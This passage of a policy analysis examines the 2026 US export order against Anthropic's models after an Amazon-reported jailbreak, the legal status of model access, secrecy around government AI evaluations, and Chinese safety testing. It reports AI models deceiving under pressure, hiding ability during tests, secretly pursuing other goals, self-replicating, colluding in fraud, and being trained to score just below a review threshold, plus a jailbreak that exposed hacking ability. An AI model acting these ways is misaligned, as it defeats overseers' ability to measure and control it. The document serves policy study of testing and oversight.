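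The comparisons don't show whether the technique would have worked on harder targets. To find out, a tester could collect tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't, then try them on Fable 5 with the jailbreak. Suppose Mythos 5 solved 30 of 40 such tasks. If the jailbroken Fable 5 solved one or two, the jailbreak would be narrow and Anthropic would be right. If it solved 25, the safeguards would have largely failed, even if Amazon's own examples were easy. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no such figures.

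Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But it could score high on discoverability, since a user might stumble on it by asking for bugs to be fixed. With such a scale, the two sides could have discussed these specific criteria on June 12 instead of arguing about whether the company was taking the problem seriously.

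Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company months earlier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. One official responded in Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit a launch, which is some evidence that the policy was not aimed only at Anthropic.

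### Whether a model's reply is an export

American export rules apply to particular items that go to foreign countries or people. To defend the order in court, the government would have had to show that it had grounds to require a license, that the rules covered the models, and that letting a foreigner use a model counted as an export.

Lutnick gave two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a BIS regulation that allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking ability gives the first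 ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in every country. Is-informed letters usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, including any red-team reports (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler's remark that is-informed letters need no interagency review addresses the BIS regulation's requirements, but not the act's.

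The models also have to be items that the rules cover. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick didn't say what. Model weights fit this definition best, because anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, under Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS didn't formally remove the control on weights until November 19, 2026 (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)), so in June 2026 it remained in the regulations but nobody was enforcing it. Reviving it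 would not have helped Lutnick much, because people who use Fable 5 never receive its weights.

Sending the weights to a server in Paris would be an export in the ordinary sense. Deemed-export rules also cover the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, though green-card holders don't count as foreign. If Anthropic gives an Indian engineer in San Francisco access to the weights, that counts as an export to India. Lutnick's order therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

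The legal case was much weaker for customers, who send a question over the internet and get text back. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with Fable 5 as a release of the model.

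The government could answer that access amounts to release because customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, which programmers write as human-readable source code and convert into object code that computers run. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every reply a release. The comparison is good, though distilling Claude on the scale Anthropic alleges seems more practical than reconstructing a large program.

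Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that a reply counts as technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would let BIS control dangerous replies without claiming that all access is an export. But it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block such replies, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's order didn't mention replies, and it applied to foreign users whether they asked Fable 5 for attack code or for help planning a holiday.

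Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacked power over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant that power, and BIS had lobbied for the bill, which has not become law (WilmerHale). In November BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips anyway. That rule works through licenses for the hardware in data centers, so it doesn't settle whether a model's reply is an export. Chinese regulators face a similar problem. They proposed export controls on some AI technology in October and, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), are still working out what should count as exporting a model.

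A court could have answered the question for the United States. On June 23, Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled, as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential." It argued that the government had exceeded both the 2018 act and the emergency-powers law often used for sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

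*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The suit therefore left the legal question open. BIS could send the same kind of letter to another developer, which would have no ruling to rely on.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The White House had asked for the limited launch because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do and told them who the partners were. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no problem with extensive safety tests but didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI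 released the model to the public in July.

The government handled this case better in some ways. GPT-5.6 was new, so no business lost a model it already relied on, and a mistake would have cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales. The request didn't depend on a disputed reading of export law. It also came after officials had seen the model's capabilities, which is closer to the early review described in the June executive order.

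It was hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense, though, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June order. One person familiar with the Anthropic letter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", even though the June order bars mandatory licensing.

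Outsiders also know less about the GPT-5.6 decision than about the Anthropic one. No leaked letter sets out the grounds, no published score set a limit GPT-5.6 had to stay below, and nobody has shown how test results decided when the public could have the model, if they did. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in delaying and approving the model.

### Choices after a worrying result

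Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies and so relies on emergency export controls and private pressure. An official who receives a bad test result has at least five options, and evidence that justifies one may not justify another.

| Option | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the safeguards | The jailbreak works repeatedly, and a retest shows that the fix stops it and close variants | Attackers may use the hole in the meantime |
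| Stage the release | The model has a dangerous ability, and defenders can use the delay to prepare | Defenders left off the list get no head start |
| Vet the customers | Risk differs between customers, and approved ones can keep others out | Officials may favor some companies |
| Restrict foreigners | Nationality is a good guide to misuse, and the developer can check it | Spies can pose as Americans |
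| Block the model | The safeguards fail broadly, attackers have no equal alternative, and milder steps won't work | Everyone loses the legitimate uses |

On the public evidence, Amazon's report justified fixing the safeguards. By Anthropic's measurements, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. A tester should measure both how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests are blocked, since a classifier that refuses everything would stop every attack. The 99% figure covers only one technique. Someone who rewords the request may get past the classifier, so the retest has to include new attempts by people who know how it works.

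Anthropic needed up to about two weeks to build this fix, and the government was right that attackers could use the hole during that time. But without shutting Fable 5 down, Anthropic could have sent every computer-security request to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready. Security staff would have lost the better model for that work, while lawyers and most other users would have noticed little difference. This would have worked only if Anthropic could recognize most such requests, which an official could have checked with a quick test. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone proposed this.

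Officials need evidence about timing to stage a release. If the new model finds flaws in hospital software, for example, they need to know how many weeks the supplier will take to repair them and how soon a Chinese open-weight model could find the same flaws. A 30-day delay is useful if repairs take three weeks and a rival model is four months away, but not if anyone can already download a model that finds those flaws.

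Vetting customers requires information that no test of the model can provide. Semafor reported that US officials worried that a Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. To judge that risk, officials would have to look at the company's owners, staff and account controls. CAISI can measure what such a partner could do with the model, but intelligence agencies are better placed to judge whether it would pass the model on.

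Blocking a release needs the strongest evidence, and the two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under a law like that, officials would have had to produce their evidence and say what would end the ban. The House members asked Lutnick for both six days after the models went offline.

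### Why a ban on all foreigners is a blunt tool

The order's legal basis was the risk from military-intelligence users in countries such as China, but Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to use Fable 5 would therefore have had to hide his location both before and after June 12. He could use a stolen American identity, pay an American to ask the questions, or set up a company in Delaware. A nationality check based on documents might well fail to detect him, while it would block honest users from countries such as France.

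Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million of them were foreigners and 1,000 of those worked for Chinese intelligence. A ban on foreigners would cut off 99,999 other people for every Chinese agent, and the agents would be best able to get around it.

Many of the others who lost access were defending computer networks. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts warned within days that the order could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. Allied governments lost the models too, and some European officials were angry to find how much they depended on decisions in Washington. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and shouldn't be read as a deliberate move against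 Europe. Foreign customers may still want a backup, and a Chinese open-weight model is an obvious one because Washington can't switch it off. An article from the think tank CEPA argues that Chinese competitors gained ground from the affair.

The ban also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that these could include the people needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick did not exempt them for Mythos 5 until two weeks later.

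The best argument for a worldwide rule is that people can evade narrower ones. If BIS had restricted only users in China, Chinese agents could have gone through Singapore or Canada, much as Chinese companies have done to rent American chips. The June order kept Chinese agents out for 18 days, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans and cut off everyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would have let Americans keep their access, and a Chinese agent with a convincing American identity could have kept access too.

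BIS could instead use is-informed letters, as it does for chips, to name the front companies and resellers it believes work for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic requires customers' data on Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, so it could search recent use for accounts that behave like theirs. Anthropic could also require proof of identity for advanced security work, whatever the user's nationality. These measures would miss some spies as well, but they would not take the model away from network defenders in allied countries.

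## Deciding who may see the results

The US government published no test results to support its order against Fable 5, so most of what the public knows about that model's safeguards comes from Anthropic. Officials who test a model have to decide who else may see the results. They can publish them, tell only the developer, share them with allied governments, or classify them.

### What there is to keep secret

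Officials can decide separately who may see the test questions, the threshold that triggers action, the procedure (who tests a model, for how long, and who gets it next) and the result.

The test questions most need to be kept secret, but testers can withhold them and still publish the results. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which it built with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withheld the 600 questions but announced that the roughly 30 models it tested generally got about half of them right, and the best about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. A Chinese developer can use these results to learn how good the best models are at chemistry,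 but it gets no questions to train on.

It is harder to decide who may see the threshold score at which a model becomes "covered". A Chinese intelligence service that knew the exact score would learn which abilities American officials fear most, but an American developer that doesn't know it can't tell whether its next model will need a review.

China would learn the least from the procedure. Knowing how many days a review lasts, or how a company can appeal, doesn't help anyone write attack code. The list of trusted partners is an exception, because a foreign spy could use it to find companies that hold a powerful unreleased model. Some partners identify themselves anyway, as Mozilla and Cloudflare did when they described the flaws they had found with Mythos.

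Some results reveal more than others. A description of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker repeat the attack, while a success rate mostly shows that such an attack is possible.

| Choice | What China could learn | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | What American models can do, and where Chinese ones fall short | Little, if testers leave out attack methods and unrepaired flaws |
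| Tell only the developer | Nothing, unless the developer leaks or announces it | Other developers may have the same weakness, and the public hears only what the company chooses to say |
| Share with allies | Nothing directly, but its spies have more places to look | The public and Congress may still hear nothing |
| Classify | The least | Developers without clearances can't fix the problem, Congress can't debate it openly, and outsiders can't check it |

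Chinese readers follow reports published in Washington. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese version of *Red Lines*, the CNAS report on Chinese AI, and includes its comparison of Chinese and American scores. A published assessment of a Chinese model also shows its developer what to improve. But fixing poor resistance to hijacking helps everyone who uses the model, and the developer could probably have discovered poor hacking ability by running public benchmarks itself. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for an unreleased American model than for a Chinese one that anyone can download.

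Officials can also publish part of a report and classify the rest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published its findings on Chinese models with two public annexes, one of them about Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and put other material in a classified annex. CAISI could likewise publish a test's score and the number of attempts, and classify the details of the attack.

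### Whether CAISI has stopped publishing

In July 2026, Transformer reported that the administration had stopped CAISI in June from publishing its model assessments. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the instruction "reportedly" came days after Trump signed the June order. Neither account names the official who gave the instruction, and the administration does not appear to have confirmed it.

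Two later publications would not fit a complete ban. NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. Officials may have stopped only reports on American models, lifted the ban within weeks, or begun to approve each report separately. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after it was finished, which would fit separate approval, but ordinary editing can also take that long.

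CAISI doesn't seem to have published an assessment of any particular model between then and the end of November. The House committee cited NIST as evidence of how well an older Zhipu model could hack, but it cited an American developer for the newest one. This suggests CAISI had published nothing on the newest model, although it may well have tested it.

The Commerce Department has also become less open about its agreements with American companies. In May it removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer.

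Withholding American test results doesn't necessarily keep the information from China. UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra in December, including how often the model took over a protected network and what each attempt cost, and anyone in China can read them. If CAISI ran similar tests and withheld the results, it mainly deprived Americans of a second measurement.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

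The June order requires the NSA's benchmarking process to be classified, but not the framework that sets the terms of early access. In August, a White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

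Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other parts of the government on September 1. The group wanted to see the framework's text and learn who takes part and what legal authority it rests on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives a further reason to ask who gets early access, arguing that the administration has used its regulatory power to pit companies against one another and retaliated against an AI company for limiting how customers could use its technology.

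The group asked the court to order a quick release because several decisions were time-sensitive. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describes California legislators voting on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and businesses investing under rules they couldn't read. Congress was also deciding whether to extend a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The law was due to expire on September 30, and GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on it. Protect Democracy had also asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms.

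The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, it told the group that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that the government had to provide:

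| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

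Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it read. So by early November, the suit had produced a list of the records but none of their contents.

The first message about trusted partners on the list is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them. The government explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. If developers propose partners from their own customers, a rural hospital that has never bought from them is unlikely to get early access.

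The government has a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names, since a customer list is valuable to competitors as well as spies. Its case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national-security exemption covers only classified information, so using it here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only part of it. But they had already gone over it with staff from at least five large companies, and a foreign intelligence service is better able than a voter to get a document that so many people have seen. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether any are safe to release.

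The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much a review would slow the United States in its race with China. According to Protect Democracy, which cites Axios, the framework would restrict the developer's own employees from using the model during the 30-day review. The June order contains no such restriction, and nobody outside the process can check whether the framework does. If the report is right, a review could slow work on the next model as well as delay a release, which would set the United States back further than one would expect from the order.

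### What export rules already publish

De Mooy, a critic of this secrecy, accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but points out that export rules have included public thresholds for decades without revealing how the government assesses products.

For example, American encryption rules control products that use an ordinary secret key longer than 56 bits. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would get through every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but would need seven months for 64-bit keys. A company can count the bits in its product and know whether the rule applies, without learning how the NSA breaks codes. Similarly, in November BIS published the amount of processing power that a Chinese company can rent without a license, and a data center can add up its chips to see if a customer is over the limit.

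The comparison is imperfect because a company chooses its key length and can count it, while a developer may not know how well a model can hack until someone tests it. Companies also design products to fit published limits, as Nvidia has done with chips for China. This does little harm if the limit measures the right thing, because a chip with less processing power is less powerful. But a developer that knew the exact pass mark on a hacking test could train its model to score just below it while keeping the ability to hack. This justifies keeping the questions and the pass mark secret, but not the kinds of ability that trigger a review. OpenAI already publicly describes its "Critical" level without revealing its tests.

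De Mooy also suggests a public screen, such as the amount of computing power used in training, to tell developers whether to expect a review. The classified tests would then decide the outcome. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A model that needed only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below both thresholds even if it were very good at hacking, so the government would need a second way to select such models for review.

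Other parts of the process don't need to be secret. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, as well as a public notice with reasons whenever a review leads to restrictions. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies currently have to disclose even that a review took place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". A company with a worse experience could say nothing, so the public would hear mostly about the reviews that went well.

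### CAISI's independence

Publishing more would help little if the administration could shape CAISI's findings. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

With a sixth of UK AISI's money, CAISI can afford fewer projects as large as UK AISI's Zero Energy range and has to rely more on tests built by others, including the companies whose models it tests. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only in private.

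More money wouldn't protect CAISI from the kind of political pressure that forced Collin Burns out as director after four days. It is reasonable to worry about Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, judging Anthropic's models, but the usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about that company. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also used to work at an AI company, OpenAI. Burns's removal shows later directors how quickly they can lose the job, but it isn't evidence that the White House punishes bad results, because he had no time to publish anything unwelcome.

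CAISI's legal position is just as weak, because no law defines its duties. Lawmakers have proposed two main remedies, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft that had not been introduced by July, would authorize $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI appears to have. It would also move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and let it license the private organizations that audit AI models. Lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January.

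Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Commerce has a conflict of interest, since it promotes American AI abroad and also publishes test results about foreign competitors. But the alternatives have conflicts too. The Pentagon wants to use the models itself and has blacklisted Anthropic, and the State Department has to negotiate with China. The Energy Department has the best facilities for secret tests, but it could easily end up publishing less. Which department houses CAISI probably matters less than whether the law gives its director a fixed term and requires a summary of every test to be published by a deadline, unless a named official explains in writing why it shouldn't be.

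Under the NSA's classified benchmark, the agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a check that doesn't depend on publication, in which federally funded research centers, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would examine the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. They would probably be good at finding technical errors and less good at resisting political pressure.

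The companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have board committees review their compliance a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors' findings could therefore reach directors without being made public.

### Sharing with Britain and other allies

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the clearest public example of CAISI and UK AISI sharing work under their memorandum of understanding. It included UK AISI's range The Last Ones, so CAISI didn't need to build its own. Both offices also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of good practices and open questions in measuring AI, according to NIST. Sharing methods like this gives an adversary little help and makes it easier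 to compare results from different countries.

Joint testing also makes it harder for either government to hide a result, because the other has it too. Secret results are harder to share, so a British tester can't compare UK AISI's findings with the NSA's benchmark unless Washington allows it. Axios reported it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond.

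Britain has its own arrangements with American developers, so it doesn't have to go through CAISI for every model. But it still depends on the US government's permission. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic made no public exception for the British office that had tested Fable 5's safeguards weeks earlier.

### Signs of political selection

A government can mislead people with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose CAISI tested five Chinese models and found them four, five, six, seven and eight months behind the best American ones, an average of six months. If it published only the three largest gaps, the average of the published results would be seven months.

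Outsiders can detect selective publication only if they know how many tests CAISI ran. Suppose it tested ten models, with five results that were favorable to the United States and five that weren't, and published five. If it chose them at random, the chance that all five would be favorable is one in 252. NIST has not provided a list of CAISI's evaluations. A public log that recorded the start of each test, even without the model's name, would make selective publication much easier to detect.

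Timing would be another sign. Officials might hold back a bad result about a Chinese model until a trade negotiation ends, or release one the week Congress votes on a ban. It would also be suspicious if CAISI changed its benchmarks or the American models it used for comparison just after a Chinese model did well, or if testers left after an unwelcome finding.

The evidence so far is mixed. CAISI has published some findings that didn't suit the administration, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower costs. But its recent public reports are about Chinese models, so American companies' weaknesses have received much less official attention. Its apparent silence since July is harder to interpret. Chinese models did well in those months, so officials who want to advertise an American lead had a reason to withhold results. Officials who want tougher measures against China had a reason to publish them, because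 a strong Chinese model supports their case.

Private tests can help make up for the lack of published government results, but they have their own problems. On November 23, the Israeli company A Security published a comparison of AI models on simulated web applications, each with 14 planted weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one weakness out of 14. The company ran each model only three times and included none of Anthropic's, so the result doesn't show that China has caught up in hacking. CAISI could run the same comparison with the best American models, including unreleased ones, and publish the scores without revealing the test questions.

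## Testing in China and talks between the two governments

In China, a company needs government approval before it can offer a new chatbot to the public. Approval depends mostly on what the chatbot says. Research institutes also test models for hacking, weapons knowledge and loss of human control, but they publish their findings as advice.

### Content checks and danger tests

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a chatbot that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment, and its provider to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard, which became the basis for a national one a year later, lists 31 risks to test for, starting with challenges to state power and "core socialist values" and later covering discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The chatbot must refuse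 at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These rules test a model's safeguards and political content, so a model capable of hacking a bank would pass if it refused to explain how. The rules may also explain part of the slant that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. CAISI's test penalizes answers that repeat the Chinese Communist Party's position on Taiwan, but such answers help a model get through the Chinese filing, so CAISI was partly measuring DeepSeek's compliance with Chinese law.

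The 2024 standard also included an instruction for companies to watch for models that could write malicious software, help make biological or chemical weapons, or copy themselves, but it set no test for these abilities. TC260, the standards committee behind it, covers similar dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it published in 2024 and expanded in 2025. The framework is guidance and sets no scores that a model has to stay below.

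The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes. It is a network of universities, state research bodies and laboratories, and has no large testing staff of its own. An American tester who wanted to compare methods would probably have to deal with a member institution, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

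Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is an early example of Chinese testing for these dangers. The lab tested 18 models available by July 10, 2025, against red and yellow lines it had developed with the research group Concordia AI. A red line marks an outcome the lab considers intolerable, and a yellow line marks a threat that could lead to one. To draw the lines, the lab considered where people would use a model, who might misuse it and what abilities they would need.

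A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the lab wants the developer to suspend development or release until the risk is lower. This is much stricter than Trump's June order, which lets the developer decide whether to release a model, but the lab can't enforce its recommendation.

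| Risk | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Capture-the-flag puzzles; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | The lab could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most in the yellow zone |
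| Deception | Lying under pressure; hiding ability during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

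The hacking result is out of date, because by the autumn of 2026 a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly build complete attacks on its own. The lab did notice that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion.

The lab's choice of models is open to the same objection as CAISI's. Eight of the 18 were Chinese, nine American and one French, but the lab left out some of the strongest American models then available, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Even so, on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60%, ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 50%.

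The lab presumably used the five closed American models as an ordinary customer would, with their safeguards on. Refusals may have lowered these models' hacking scores, so the finding that no model crossed the yellow line is less certain for them than for the open-weight models.

The lab wanted a more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion about biology. Another reason for concern is that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to the CNAS report *Red Lines* (in the Chinese version published by Huxiu). Neither result shows how much R1 would help an amateur in a laboratory, where the 2025 trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from American models. According to CNAS, the most rigorous US studies of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have not included Chinese models.

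A newer report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), recommends testing for such dangers before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. The report does not represent the views of any government or company, so the staff's involvement is not evidence that their companies run the tests it recommends.

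### Early access and release abroad

The filing gives the Chinese government a legal right to check a chatbot before the public can use it, a right the US government lacks. But the 2023 measures are limited to services for the public in China, and they exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. As written, they also don't seem to cover a company that posts a model's weights for foreigners to download.

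It is unclear whether Chinese intelligence agencies or the military get to use new models before release, as the NSA did with Mythos. China's 2017 intelligence law would help them demand early access, and a developer would find it hard to refuse. That makes early access plausible, but the law isn't evidence that anyone has used it for this purpose. The published filing rules wouldn't reveal early access either, because an agency that wanted a model for hacking would have no reason to go through the internet regulator.

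Beijing has reportedly talked with developers about limiting releases abroad and has proposed some export controls. These don't yet amount to a general ban, and Zhipu has meanwhile published the weights of GLM-5.3. If Beijing kept the best models inside China, outside testers would see only what it allowed developers to release, and estimates of the capability gap would become much less reliable.

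### A Chinese reading of American assessments

Huxiu republished the Chinese version of *Red Lines* from the magazine Beijing Cultural Review, with an introduction that disputes the motives behind such reports more than their measurements. The introduction calls the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and argues that the security threats it describes ultimately serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. It also argues that the United States is concerned because the spread of Chinese AI threatens its power to cut other countries off from software they depend on, as it did with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

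The introduction is a response to a think tank, but its objection would also apply to CAISI. The objection is a fair reason to check how American officials use a test result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

The Chinese version also describes the hacking requests, which R1 answered too often, as ones that "the American side" considers harmful. The dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed that a request to find a flaw in a program can come from a defender or an attacker. Two governments could therefore run the same refusal test and disagree about which answers were failures.

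American assessments can also please Chinese readers. The headline of one summary of an American report calls it a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts, and the summary's first point is that China's AI is close to the American frontier in military ability. A US official who publishes a Chinese model's high score to justify tougher controls may also be promoting that model in China.

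### The dialogue announced in September 2026

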